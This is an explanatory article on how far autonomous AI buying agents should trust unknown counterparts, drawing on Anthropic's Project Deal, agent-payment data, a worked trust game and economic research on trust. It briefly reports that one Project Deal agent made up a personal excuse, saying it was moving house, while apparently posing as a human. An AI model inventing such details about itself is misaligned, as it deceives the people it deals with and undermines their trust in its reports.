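# How much autonomous AI agents should trust unfamiliar agents in open markets

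## What does it mean for an AI agent to trust a stranger in an open market?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, selling or hiring, on behalf of a person or organisation, which economists call its principal. Some agents fill a shopping basket and wait for the principal to approve it, while others control a wallet and spend from it without asking. Both kinds deal with a counterpart, which may be a shop, a person or another agent. In an open market, which anybody may enter without approval, the counterpart is usually a stranger, meaning the agent knows nothing specific about it. The agent must decide how much risk to its principal to accept when dealing with that stranger. An agent's default is the way it treats counterparts it knows nothing specific about.

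### A market run by agents, among colleagues

A small, well-documented example is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which the AI company's model, Claude, traded the belongings of employees in its San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they liked to bargain. Each volunteer got a $100 budget and an agent with instructions drawn from the interview. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without human approval. In the run that Anthropic treated as real, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

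Anthropic ran the same market three more times in parallel for study. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. For the same item, Opus sellers earned $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

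The principals did not notice the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a seven-point fairness scale, where 4 was the balanced middle, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 ranked the Haiku results higher, a split that chance could easily produce.

Haiku bargained badly here, but nobody cheated. The result still bears on trust, because a principal who cannot tell a good deal from a poor one will have trouble correcting an agent that is too credulous or too suspicious. People notice when a snowboard never arrives, but they are much less likely to notice when their agent turns down a good offer.

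Participants in Project Deal had little reason to doubt that the other side would deliver, because every principal worked for the same company. Sellers handed over their goods in person at the office, Anthropic settled the balances through gift cards, and a seller who failed to deliver would have had to face the buyer at work. One participant told Claude that, with coworkers on the other side, "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler." Strangers in an open market have no shared employer to give them this trust. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and adds in a footnote that trading without human sign-off is not how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world.

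Even in this friendly setting, an agent's account of itself could be false. During a long negotiation over a free day with someone's dog, one agent apologised for its slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online. An agent among strangers would have to allow for made-up details like this as well as deliberate fraud.

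### What agents were buying in late 2026

Outside the office, agents' purchases are growing very fast from a very small base, and many of the figures come from companies with something to sell. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a tally by the fraud-prevention company Forter across the merchants in its network, put orders placed by agents between 26 and 30 November 2026 at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The multiple is so large mostly because there were so few such orders a year earlier. The average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Muse, a personal agent that Meta introduced only in September, placed 53% of the agent orders in the week to 29 November. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports a statement from Meta that is consistent with Forter's data, saying that shopping was the most common use of Muse and that purchases averaged over $200.

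However, AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to the consultancy Bain, cited in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Wahba also describes a test in which the card network Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion. More than half of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but just 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

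Muse does not yet require that much. Stripe, the payments company whose Link wallet Muse uses, has consumers approve the total of every purchase in the chat. If a shop does not take Link, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card that works only for that purchase. Approving the total protects the principal from an unexpectedly large bill, but it does much less to establish that the seller is honest. The approval step also may not last. *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes Stripe's plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without asking. OpenAI's Wallet, which Wahba dates to November, already lets agents pay within limits that the customer sets.

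*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for systems that need no human approval for each transaction. It grades autonomy from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, the agent only advises. At level 1, it carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction, and humans deal with exceptions. At level 2, it acts freely within a policy, and humans review it occasionally. At level 3, humans set goals and constraints and leave the rest to the agent. The Project Deal agents come close to level 3. Muse, the busiest shopping agent of the season, falls outside the definition as Stripe describes it, so it is a poor guide to how agents fare without human supervision.

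Software that pays other software comes closer to an open market. Under a protocol called x402, a server answers a request with a price, the agent's wallet pays in digital currency, and the agent gets its data. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million agent payments on one blockchain, Base. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), 87% of them were for between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, most often for answers from a language model, then for data and search. *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) found that volume on x402 had fallen 93% during 2026. The two reports are compatible, since a running total keeps rising even when volume falls, but citing the 138 million as a sign of a boom is misleading without the 93%.

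Trade in which both buyer and seller are agents is smaller still. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a live dashboard of agent payments, shows about $1.0 million settled between agents in all. Mao and colleagues repeat a figure of over $3 million for a single platform, Virtuals, all of it without verification or escrow (payment that a third party or a program holds until the buyer accepts the work). That figure is unaudited and comes from people who were proposing a standard to fix the problem. Even the larger sum is tiny compared with ordinary retail, so most conclusions about trust between agents have to come from theory, experiments and older human markets.

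### Why open entry produces strangers

People mostly buy from the same few shops, out of habit and because looking around is tiresome. An agent can compare every offer each time it buys, so it has little reason to return to the same seller. Protocols like x402 remove the remaining ties between buyer and seller because, as FintecDaily points out, the buyer needs no account, access key or human approval. Sellers can enter the market just as easily, whether or not they are honest.

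The payment records partly fit this picture. Of the 39,843 addresses that ASPERN has recorded making a payment, about half (19,701) paid only once, and ASPERN can identify the agent behind only 584. But one operator can hold many addresses, so the number of addresses is not the number of agents, and just 446 steady addresses send 87% of all the payments ASPERN records. Counts of payers don't show whether these regular payers keep to the same sellers.

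Shops have the same difficulty when agents come to buy. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions that the security vendor Arkose Labs observed between July and September carried no verified identity. Similarly, Forter's data show that 80% of agent orders in the week of 23 November went through shops' ordinary web pages, with the agent filling in forms as a human would, up from 15% in early September. The rest used protocols built for agents.

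Some markets restrict which agents can take part. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), and Birch describes Mastercard's rule that only registered agents may transact on its system. Birch argues that a merchant needs to know which agent is ordering, for whom, and whether that person really told it to. A card network's registration settles only the first of these, and it doesn't prove good conduct. The buyer's agent, in turn, must work out whether the merchant is a real business and whether the bank account is the right one.

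### Trust, trustworthiness and two ways to measure trust

An agent trusts another when it accepts the risk of loss from the other's conduct, for example by not checking that conduct. Trustworthiness is the other party's disposition to honour that trust even when cheating would pay more at that moment. A seller that delivers only because it would otherwise forfeit a large deposit has not shown trustworthiness in this sense, since cheating would not have paid. Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other, so a buyer can lose its money by trusting cheats, and an honest seller can make no sales because nobody trusts it.

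Generalized trust is the willingness to deal with strangers in general, and it differs from trust in known partners. An agent that has bought clean data from one supplier four hundred times has evidence about that supplier, but may still have no confidence in newcomers. Project Deal depended on this partner-specific trust. When an agent meets another for the first time, it has to rely on generalized trust.

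Researchers can measure trust as risky cooperation, where an agent goes ahead with a deal that could hurt it, or as reduced monitoring, where it inspects its counterpart less. These measures can give opposite results. Suppose an agent hires strangers to label images. If inspection becomes much easier, the agent may hire far more strangers and inspect every batch they return. Its trust has then risen if researchers count deals, but fallen if they count inspections. Any claim that agents trust "too much" or "too little" therefore depends on which measure was used.

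### The trust game

A simple game illustrates both meanings of trust. A buyer meets a seller but cannot tell whether it is honest or a cheat. The buyer can refuse to deal, buy without checking, or pay 0.5 for a check that reveals a cheat before any loss. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Buyer's choice | Seller is honest | Seller is a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Buy without checking | 2, 2 | −8, 6 |
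| Check, then buy only if honest | 1.5, 2 | −0.5, 0 |

The game's numbers are illustrative, but they could describe a sale in which the buyer pays 8 for goods it values at 10. An honest seller spends 6 to make the goods, so each side gains 2. A cheat spends 2 on looking plausible, takes the 8 and delivers nothing, for a gain of 6. In this game, a trustworthy seller is one that accepts a gain of 2 when it could have gained 6 by cheating.

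The buyer's best choice depends on the share of sellers who are honest, *h*. Buying without a check yields 2*h* − 8(1 − *h*) on average, or 10*h* − 8. Checking first yields 1.5*h* − 0.5(1 − *h*), or 2*h* − 0.5. If no check existed, the buyer would need at least 80% of sellers to be honest before dealing with strangers. With the check available, dealing becomes worthwhile once *h* passes 25%, and skipping the check is better only above 93.75%. At 90% honesty, an unchecked purchase earns 1 on average, while checking first earns 1.3.

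Real agents face a harder problem because they do not know *h*, their checks make mistakes, and a check has to be cheap relative to the deal. The check here costs a quarter of the buyer's gain. At that ratio, if a three-cent data request leaves the buyer one cent better off, a check can cost no more than a quarter of a cent.

These thresholds also count only the buyer's payoffs. When a buyer refuses an honest seller, it gives up 2, and the seller also loses 2, which doesn't affect the buyer's payoff. Gaps like this are the basis for the claim that agents left to themselves will trust too little. Two questions therefore arise when an agent faces a seller it has never met: whether to refuse, check or buy unchecked, and whether the choice that is best for its own principal is also best for everyone else in the market.

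## Why might agents trust strangers less than is best for the market as a whole?

Suppose that 70% of the sellers in an open market are honest, but buyers can't tell which ones. With the payoffs of the trust game, a buyer that deals with a random seller loses 1 on average, so an agent that looks after its principal will refuse. Honest sellers lose when it turns them away, and economists call that loss an externality because it falls on others rather than on the chooser. When some of the benefits of a choice go to others, people tend to make it less often than would be best for everyone affected, which is the basic argument that agents will trust too little.

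### Whose gains count?

*A theory of social capital and trust* (Dupont and Karpoff, 2025) derives a general form of the buyer's own rule. A buyer who gains *g* from an honest seller and loses *c* to a cheat should deal if the chance of honesty is at least *c*/(*c* + *g*). With a gain of 2 and a loss of 8, that gives the trust game's 80%. The threshold depends on the deal, not on the buyer. The paper contrasts a haircut, which people will risk with almost any barber, with brain surgery. An agent that pays three cents for data worth four needs at least 75% of sellers to be honest. If it also has to hand over its principal's passwords, it needs a far higher share.

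The sociologist James Coleman likewise treated trust as a bet that depends on the expected gain and loss. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how network marketing recruiters exploit this. Their stories make the costs of signing up friends and relatives look like benefits, until joining seems rational. An agent that correctly weighs expected gain against expected loss can still lose money if a seller has shaped its estimates.

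The rule that is best for buyers and honest sellers together takes into account the seller's gain of 2 as well as the buyer's. A deal with an honest seller is then worth 4, while a deal with a cheat still loses 8. If *h* is the share of honest sellers, the average value of a deal is 4*h* − 8(1 − *h*), or 12*h* − 8, which is positive once *h* passes 67%. When *h* is between 67% and 80%, buyers refuse deals that would be worthwhile overall.

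The threshold falls much further, to 33%, if the cheat's gain of 6 counts too. The market then loses only the 2 that the cheat spends on looking plausible, since the other 6 just changes hands. Dupont and Karpoff add up gains this way. In their model, a naive tourist who trusts local sellers more than the odds justify may end up worse off, but the total gain from trade generally rises when buyers are more trusting.

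This makes blind trust look better than it is. Cheats who can make 6 from each victim will compete for victims, for instance with more convincing fake reviews, and whatever they spend on this is also wasted. If they spend the whole 6, the buyer's entire loss of 8 is a loss to the market, and the threshold rises back to 67%.

Including the check, which costs 0.5, adds two thresholds. The table shows the share of honest sellers above which each choice becomes the better one.

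| Choice | For the buyer alone | For buyers and honest sellers | Counting cheats' gains too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy unchecked rather than refuse | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Check rather than refuse | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Buy unchecked rather than check | 93.75% | 93.75% | 75% |

When buyers can check a seller first, they refuse too often only if between 12.5% and 25% of sellers are honest. Above 25%, the buyer checks and every honest seller makes its sale. At 20%, for example, the buyer would lose 0.1 on average by checking, while sellers would gain 0.4. The buyer therefore refuses, and the market misses a net gain of 0.3. But a market in which four out of five sellers cheat is unlikely to last, so these refusals may rarely matter.

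The bottom row of the table matters more for how agents should behave. An honest seller earns 2 whether or not the buyer checks first, so it gains nothing when the buyer skips the check. Unless the market's total includes cheats' gains, buying unchecked becomes best for the buyer and for the market at the same point, 93.75%. The honest seller's gain from a sale is therefore a reason for agents to deal with more strangers, but not to check them less.

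This result depends on checking being cheap. If checking cost 1.5 instead of 0.5, buyers would refuse to trade whenever fewer than 75% of sellers were honest, even though trade with checking would be worthwhile once at least 37.5% were honest. Agents that buy data for a few cents are likely to be in this position.

The seller's gain also depends on the price. If competition drove the price down from 8 to the 6 that an honest seller spends on the goods, the seller would lose nothing when a buyer refused, and the private and social thresholds would be equal. This is less likely for sellers of data or language-model answers, because much of their cost is fixed and so most of the price of one extra sale is a gain to them.

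### How economists came to see trust as an externality

The idea that markets run short of trust goes back at least to Kenneth Arrow's "Gifts and Exchanges" (1972). Arrow held that almost every commercial transaction contains an element of trust, and that a lack of mutual confidence could explain much of the world's economic backwardness. Algan's *Trust and social capital* explains that some markets never form without informal trust because no contract can cover everything that might happen.

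In *The Limits of Organization* (1974), Arrow called trust an externality. He argued that it makes an economy more productive but that people cannot simply buy it, because if you have to buy trust, "you already have some doubts about what you've bought."

George Akerlof had already described the missing trade in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), but he blamed it on dishonesty. He argued that the cost of dishonesty includes both what victims lose and the honest business that cheats drive out of the market. In a market with 70% honest sellers and no checks, cheats take no money because nobody buys. The whole cost is lost trade, worth 4 for every meeting with an honest seller, or 2.8 per meeting on average.

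Persuading buyers to take more risks may help if the problem is a lack of trust, but if dishonesty is the cause, as in Akerlof's account, it makes more sense to act against dishonest sellers. Arrow did not separate the two problems, since he listed both trust and truth-telling as externalities.

Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, argued more fully that people create too little social capital (the networks, norms and shared expectations that make cooperation easier) because most of its benefits go to others. Coleman's example is the handful of parents, usually mothers without full-time jobs, who keep a school's network of parents going. A mother who leaves to take a full-time job may be making the right choice for her family, but other parents lose the contacts that depended on her.

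This argument only partly fits open markets, because the parents Coleman describes know one another and strangers do not. His data also don't measure the externality in his theory. The dropout rate was 11.8% among students who had never changed schools because of a family move and 23.1% among those who had done so twice. These figures show how the students who moved fared, whereas the externality would fall on the families they left behind. When Coleman discusses trust itself, he writes about trustworthiness. He says that people deciding whether to honour someone's trust consider what they themselves would gain or lose, and ignore how much their reliability helps everyone else.

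Dasgupta (2011) argues in *A Matter of Trust* that there is a case for public subsidy where forming a connection benefits third parties. But he adds that connections can also harm outsiders, as when hostile groups build rival networks, and that people then form too many of them. So an externality alone doesn't prove that there is too little trust, since the harm to others may be larger than the benefit.

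### Who goes first with a newcomer?

A purchase from a newcomer also produces information that other buyers can use. Suppose that one unchecked purchase reveals to everyone whether a seller is honest, and that ten other buyers would then deal with an honest seller. The first buyer expects 10*h* − 8, as before. The ten later buyers each gain 2 if the seller is honest and lose nothing if it isn't, so together they expect 20*h*. The first purchase is worthwhile for buyers as a group when 30*h* exceeds 8, or when *h* is above about 27%, but the first buyer bears the whole risk and needs *h* to be above 80%. Employers who hire novices online create a similar benefit for later employers.

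Each buyer would therefore prefer somebody else to go first. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) analyses this problem for players who face the same uncertain option and can learn from each other's attempts. Information becomes a public good, so players free-ride on others' experiments. The paper also finds an encouragement effect that works against this. A player who expects others to experiment in future has a reason to experiment more today, because doing so brings forward the others' results.

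The shortage of trials depends on whether players can see each other's results. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) studied two players who take turns choosing between a safe option that pays nothing and a risky one that costs something to try. The risky option pays off some of the time if it is good and never if it is bad. For illustration, suppose that a trial costs 1, that a good option pays 10 in 30% of trials, and that the players initially think the option is equally likely to be good or bad. They also value payoffs 10% less for each round they wait.

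If every trial fails, the best plan for the two players together is to give up after 8 trials. When all results are public, the formulas in the paper imply that the players stop after 6, because neither considers how its trials benefit the other.

The players experiment more when they can see each other's choices but not the results. A player who keeps going may have had a success, so the other stays hopeful for longer. This gives a player who has had only failures a reason to continue, to encourage the other to experiment more. Renault and colleagues prove that the players never make fewer trials than they would with public results. In equilibria where the players don't randomise, they make at least the socially best number of trials and at most twice that number, or between 8 and 16 in the example.

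Payments on a public blockchain resemble the case with hidden results. Anyone can see that an agent paid a seller, but only the buyer knows whether the data was any good. Agents that take each other's purchases as a good sign might therefore give newcomers too many chances instead of too few. The model has only two players and no seller who sets prices or cheats on purpose, so it is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a real market, but it does show that shared learning doesn't always lead to too little trust.

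Going first is less of a problem for large buyers. A buyer that expects to make all ten later purchases itself gets the full benefit of the first trial. The operators behind the few hundred addresses that dominate ASPERN's payment records may have enough repeat business to make trying newcomers worthwhile.

The first purchase may also reveal less than the example assumes. *Trust as a Commodity* (Dasgupta, 1988) argues that dishonest people invest in their reputations just as honest people do, and that both may behave honestly for different reasons. A dishonest seller will deliver good data on a three-cent order if that wins it a three-hundred-dollar order.

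### Can sellers pay buyers to take the risk?

An honest seller that would gain from a sale can offer the buyer part of that gain by lowering its price. With 70% honest sellers and no checks, cutting the price from 8 to 7 lets the buyer break even, because it gains 3 from an honest seller and loses 7 to a cheat. The honest seller earns 1 instead of nothing. Honest sellers can cut the price as far as 6, their cost, and at that price buyers will deal whenever more than 60% of sellers are honest. In this example, bargaining therefore allows all the worthwhile deals that buyers were refusing when 67% to 80% of sellers were honest, without making anyone more trusting.

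A newcomer can accept a lower price if it expects to sell again. When only half of sellers are honest, the price has to fall to 5 before buyers will take the risk, so an honest newcomer loses 1 on its first sale. One later sale at the usual price more than makes up for that. By taking the first loss, the newcomer pays for the information that its later customers use.

Introductory pricing can even lead buyers to experiment too much. Bergemann and Välimäki (2000), in *Experimentation in Markets*, modelled a new product of unknown quality whose performance everyone can observe. In a single market, shared learning and sellers' strategic pricing together lead buyers to try the product more than is efficient. Their discussion paper *Market Experimentation and Pricing* reports the same result for two competing firms and calls it surprising.

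QuantEcon's *Market Diffusion with Two-Sided Learning*, a lecture on a related model, explains how pricing can have this effect. Both the established firm and the newcomer want more information about the new product, but only the newcomer's sales provide it. The established firm therefore competes less hard, and the newcomer wins more of the early sales. In that model, buyers experiment too much when they are pessimistic about the new product and too little when they are optimistic. This counts against the claim that agents trust strangers too little, since buyers facing unknown sellers have good reason to be pessimistic. However, *Experimentation in Markets* finds that if a newcomer launches in many separate markets, sales approach the efficient path as the number of markets grows.

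In the lecture's model, sellers know no more about the new product than buyers do. But a cheat knows that it is a cheat, so discounts work badly against fraud. A cheat can match any price an honest seller offers. It spends only 2 on looking plausible, so it still makes money at prices well below the honest seller's cost of 6. A very low price may therefore be a warning sign, which leaves the buyer with the doubts that Arrow described.

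A guarantee does better if somebody can enforce it. If a seller has to return the 8 whenever it fails to deliver, a cheat loses 2 and has no reason to enter the market. An honest seller will offer the guarantee as long as doing so costs less than the 2 it earns from the sale. That cost includes refunds to buyers who falsely claim that the goods never arrived. But a cheat can promise a refund and disappear, so the guarantee needs a deposit, an escrow account or a court that can find the seller.

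Both remedies work poorly for very small purchases. On a three-cent deal, haggling or running a guarantee can easily cost more than the two sides gain. A new seller may also lack the money to post a deposit or sell at a loss. Even if it can afford an introductory discount, it will not earn the money back unless customers return. Undersupply is therefore most plausible where deals are small, sellers are new and buyers rarely return.

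### Expectations that confirm themselves

Buyers' trust can also determine whether honest sellers stay in the market. Suppose an honest seller has to spend 1 on each prospective customer to keep a genuine service running, before knowing whether that customer will buy. It earns 2 from each sale, so it breaks even when half of them buy. If fewer than half buy, honest sellers leave, the share of cheats rises, and buyers' wariness becomes justified. If most buy, honest sellers stay, and buyers have better reason to trust sellers. Each buyer's decision makes one outcome or the other slightly more likely, but a buyer looking only at its own payoffs has no reason to consider this.

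Dasgupta's 2011 paper describes a related case with two people. A supplier provides materials worth $4,000, and a producer turns them into goods worth $8,000, giving up other work worth $2,000. They agree to split the $2,000 surplus, but the supplier sells the goods and could keep all the money. Cheating would bring him a one-time profit of $4,000, but he would lose his $1,000 share every year from then on, because the producer would never work for him again. Dasgupta discounts these future losses by the yearly risk that the opportunity won't come up again, and finds that the supplier does better by being honest if that risk is below one third.

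Even when the risk is low enough, the two may fail to cooperate because each expects the other to cheat. Dasgupta finds this disturbing, and adds that a society can go from trust to distrust very quickly but takes much longer to recover.

Two agents that will probably never meet again are far above Dasgupta's limit of one third, so the prospect of future business can't keep them honest. They have to rely on expectations about sellers in general. Dupont and Karpoff count the effect on these expectations as a benefit to the whole community when a seller keeps its word and a loss when it cheats. Honest dealing strengthens the norm of honesty and makes further honest dealing more likely, while cheating can start what they call a corruption trap.

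In the model, a buyer that trusts a seller gives it the chance to strengthen the norm by being honest or weaken it by cheating. The model also depends on guilt and social disapproval to restrain sellers, and AI agents may not respond to either as people do.

### The harm done by blind trust

The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that people who call for more trust should usually ask for more trustworthiness instead. Algan notes that Hardin saw trust as a matter of knowledge and belief. On that view, trusting someone makes sense only if the person is in fact trustworthy, so the scarce thing is trustworthiness.

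The trust game mostly supports Hardin. If 60% of sellers are honest and buyers can't check them, a buyer persuaded to deal anyway loses 2 on average, while honest sellers gain only 1.2. If the share of honest sellers rose to 90%, buyers would gain 1 on average and would need no persuading. But when 67% to 80% of sellers are honest, more trust would help buyers and honest sellers as a group even if no seller became more honest.

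Unchecked trust also does harm by paying cheats. Suppose a cheat has to spend 1 on each buyer it approaches and makes 6 from each buyer that doesn't check. Cheating is then profitable as soon as more than one buyer in six buys unchecked. An agent that skips its checks therefore risks its own principal's money and helps to keep cheats in business. Their numbers can grow if cheating earns more than honest selling.

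Agents may also check sellers less than is best for the market. If cheats can't tell in advance which buyers will check, each additional check makes cheating less profitable across the market, but the buyer that pays for the check gets only a small part of this benefit. When 95% of sellers are honest, a buyer earns 1.4 on average with a check and 1.5 without one. Suppose all buyers therefore stop checking, and the honest share falls to 90% as cheats move in. An unchecked purchase then earns only 1 on average. Even if every buyer starts checking again, each earns 1.3, which is less than the 1.4 it would have earned if they had all kept checking.

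A check is worth much more when buyers share the result. Ten buyers who each check the same seller spend 5 in total to learn what they could have learned from one check for 0.5. If the first buyer shares its result with ten others, the check is worth its cost to the group even when only about 2% of newcomers are honest. But each buyer then has a reason to wait for another to pay for the check, just as each has a reason to wait for another to make the first purchase.

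A reward for trusting strangers could backfire if agents could earn it by skipping checks. Paying for the first check on each newcomer and publishing the result would help honest sellers find buyers and make cheating harder.

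## What do human economies show about too little and too much trust?

The trust game's payoffs are invented, so the game can't show whether real buyers and sellers trust too little. Economists have looked for an answer in countries' growth rates, people's incomes and online marketplaces. The marketplace studies are closest to AI agents' situation because they involve strangers dealing with each other online. The country studies are more famous but much harder to interpret.

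### Do countries grow faster when people trust strangers?

Most country studies rely on one survey question, which asks whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful" in dealing with them. Researchers treat the answers as a measure of generalized trust. Algan reports that more than 68% of Norwegians choose the trusting answer, compared with 4% of people in Trinidad and Tobago.

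In 1997, Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer compared survey answers about trust with economic growth in 29 market economies. According to *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000), they found that a country one standard deviation higher in trust could expect growth more than half a standard deviation higher. That is a large difference, but the sample is small and the cause could run the other way, since people who live with honest courts and growing incomes have good reason to trust strangers. In *Trusting Strangers*, Stolle (2002) cites later work in which trust still predicted growth after researchers accounted for property rights, contract enforcement and corruption, but she regards cause and effect as an open question.

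In 2010, Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc tried to measure how trust affects income, using data on the descendants of immigrants to the United States. Children inherit some of their parents' trust, so the survey answers of Americans whose ancestors left Italy at different times give a rough idea of how trust in Italy changed. They then compared each country's changes in trust with its changes in income. They estimated that if people had inherited as much trust as Swedes, income per person in 2000 would have been 6% higher in the United Kingdom, 17% higher in Italy, 59% higher in Mexico and 546% higher in Africa.

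This method keeps today's prosperity from influencing the measure of trust, and comparing each country with itself removes fixed differences such as geography. The method can't rule out that an unmeasured change, such as better local government, raised both trust and income. Emigrants may also have differed from the people who stayed. The African figure also assumes that the relationship holds over a very large change in trust.

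Even if the estimates are right, they describe norms that families pass down over generations, so honesty can grow along with trust. A developer can make millions of agents more trusting overnight with a software update, without making the sellers they meet any more honest. The growth studies don't measure the effects of increasing trust this way.

Trust might matter more where courts are weak, which would be relevant to agents that make cross-border trades worth a few cents. Schwarz, Havranek and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Rule of Law, and the Size Premium*, tested a version of this idea using 1,613 estimates, from 105 studies in 31 countries, of the extra return that investors earn on shares in small firms, which are harder to check than large ones. Where the rule of law was weak, higher trust was associated with a smaller premium, and this link faded as the law got stronger. But the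 pattern was imprecise and became weaker without the American data, and the researchers make no causal claim. Stronger law was also associated with a larger premium, contrary to the intuition that better courts help small firms most. These results are slim evidence for setting any agent's default level of trust.

### Does the survey measure trust or honesty?

Glaeser and colleagues compared answers to the survey question with behaviour involving real money. They surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates, and a few weeks later 196 of them took part in experiments. In the main experiment, students met in pairs and then separated. One student, the sender, got $15 and could pass any part of it to the other. The experimenters doubled whatever the sender passed on, and the recipient decided how much to return.

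Senders who had said that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The answer was a better predictor of what recipients did, as those who gave it returned a share of the money about 11 percentage points larger. Answers to specific questions about past behaviour, such as lending money to friends or leaving the door unlocked, helped predict how much senders would risk.

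If the survey question mainly measures trustworthiness, Knack and Keefer may have found that countries with more honest people grow faster, not that countries do better when people take more risks on strangers. This would support Hardin's view that trustworthiness is what's scarce.

The experiment was too small to settle the matter. About 71% of senders sent the full $15, which left little variation to explain, and the data could not rule out a true difference of $2 between trusting and wary senders. Algan describes a later project, TrustLab, that ran similar games with about 1,000 people in each of several countries. People who gave more trusting survey answers also tended to behave more trustingly in those games, and their answers partly reflected how trustworthy they expected others to be.

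The average payoffs in the Harvard game also illustrate the externality argument. Senders risked $12.41 on average and got back $12.30, so they lost 11 cents by trusting. Recipients kept about $12.50, so the entire gain from trust went to them. Most senders sent everything they had, even though a sender who cared only about money had no reason to send anything.

Students who would see each other around campus had motives that an agent may lack. Recipients returned more to people they had known longer, and they returned a share about 17 percentage points lower when the sender came from a different country. These effects rest on friendship and prejudice, so they may not carry over to software. An agent that strictly follows its principal's interests might send much less than the students did.

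### How much trust pays best?

People can also trust too little for their own good, without any externality. Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2009), in *The Right Amount of Trust*, looked for this in the European Social Survey, which asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how far others can be trusted. In their main comparison, of 102,298 responses, income rises with trust up to a score of about 7 and then falls. People who answered 0 earned 14% less than those at the peak, roughly what people lose by not having a college degree, and people who answered 10 earned 7.3% less.

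The paper's explanation is that both groups misjudge other people. In its model, an investor gives a partner an amount *S*. An honest partner produces something with it and returns γ*f*(*S*), while a cheat keeps everything. The investor believes that a share τ of partners are honest, and invests until the expected return on one more dollar equals a dollar, so that τγ*f*′(*S*) = 1. If the true share is π, the average profit is πγ*f*(*S*) − *S*, which is highest when τ equals π.

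Suppose an honest partner's payment grows with the square root of the investment. The average profit is then proportional to τ(2π − τ), where π is the share of partners who are honest and τ is the share the investor believes are honest. If 70% of partners are honest, an investor who believes this gets 0.49 on that scale. One who thinks only 40% are honest gets 0.40, as does one who thinks everyone is, so either mistake costs 18% of the profit. An investor who trusts nobody doesn't invest and makes no profit.

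Butler and colleagues find that the level of trust that maximises income is usually above the average person's. In a country where the average answer is 5, they estimate it at 6.7, so the typical person seems to be a little too suspicious for their own good. But once the researchers allowed for the fact that victims become warier, people who trusted more were also more likely to report that banks, food shops, second-hand sellers or repairers had cheated them.

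High income might also make people more trusting, for instance by making losses easier to bear. Butler and colleagues try to account for this by using the part of trust that persists across generations. They add that this effect would not explain why the most trusting people earn less. That drop in income depends heavily on people who answered 10, but it also appears in a separate Swedish survey, where that answer is more common.

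The general lesson should apply to software, since an agent that misjudges sellers' honesty will lose money whether it trusts too much or too little. The score of 7 does not apply, because nobody knows what share of honest sellers it corresponds to. The study also counts only the respondent's own income and does not measure how extra trust benefits honest partners or keeps cheats in business.

An agent's mistakes about sellers cost its principal money, so the agent already has a reason to correct them. Better estimates would fix the problem that Butler and colleagues describe, but not the externality.

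### Why mistaken distrust lasts

People who trust too much find out when somebody cheats them, but people who trust too little usually don't discover their mistake, because they never see how the people they distrusted would have behaved. In "Why So Cynical?" (2010), the psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning showed participants short videos of other people and asked them to decide whether to trust each one in a game for money. Participants greatly underestimated how many would honour their trust. Some participants then learned how every person in the videos had behaved, while others learned this only about the people they had trusted. Only the participants who learned about everyone became less cynical.

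This finding should carry over to agents because it comes from missing data, not human feelings. Suppose an agent can't check sellers and believes that 70% of them are honest. In the trust game, it buys only if it believes at least 80% are honest, so it refuses. Even if 95% are honest, it never makes the purchase that would correct its estimate. An agent that wrongly believes that 95% are honest will keep buying, lose money and lower its estimate. Undertrust therefore lasts longer than overtrust in a market.

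An agent is better off if it can see other buyers' results or check sellers itself, since a check reveals whether a seller is honest even if the agent doesn't buy. In their experiment, Fetchenhauer and Dunning supplied the missing information for free, which rarely happens in a market.

People who distrust strangers also tend to stay with partners they know. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argued that this is safer but makes them miss better offers elsewhere, and that generalized trust frees people to leave. In an experiment he published with Karen Cook and Motoki Watabe in 1998, American and Japanese participants traded repeatedly and could choose to stay with the same partner. They stayed more often when partners had a chance to cheat, and people with low generalized trust stayed most often. Consistent with this account, Stolle reports in her review that generalized trust matters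 for cooperation mainly in one-off encounters, and much less once people deal repeatedly with a particular partner.

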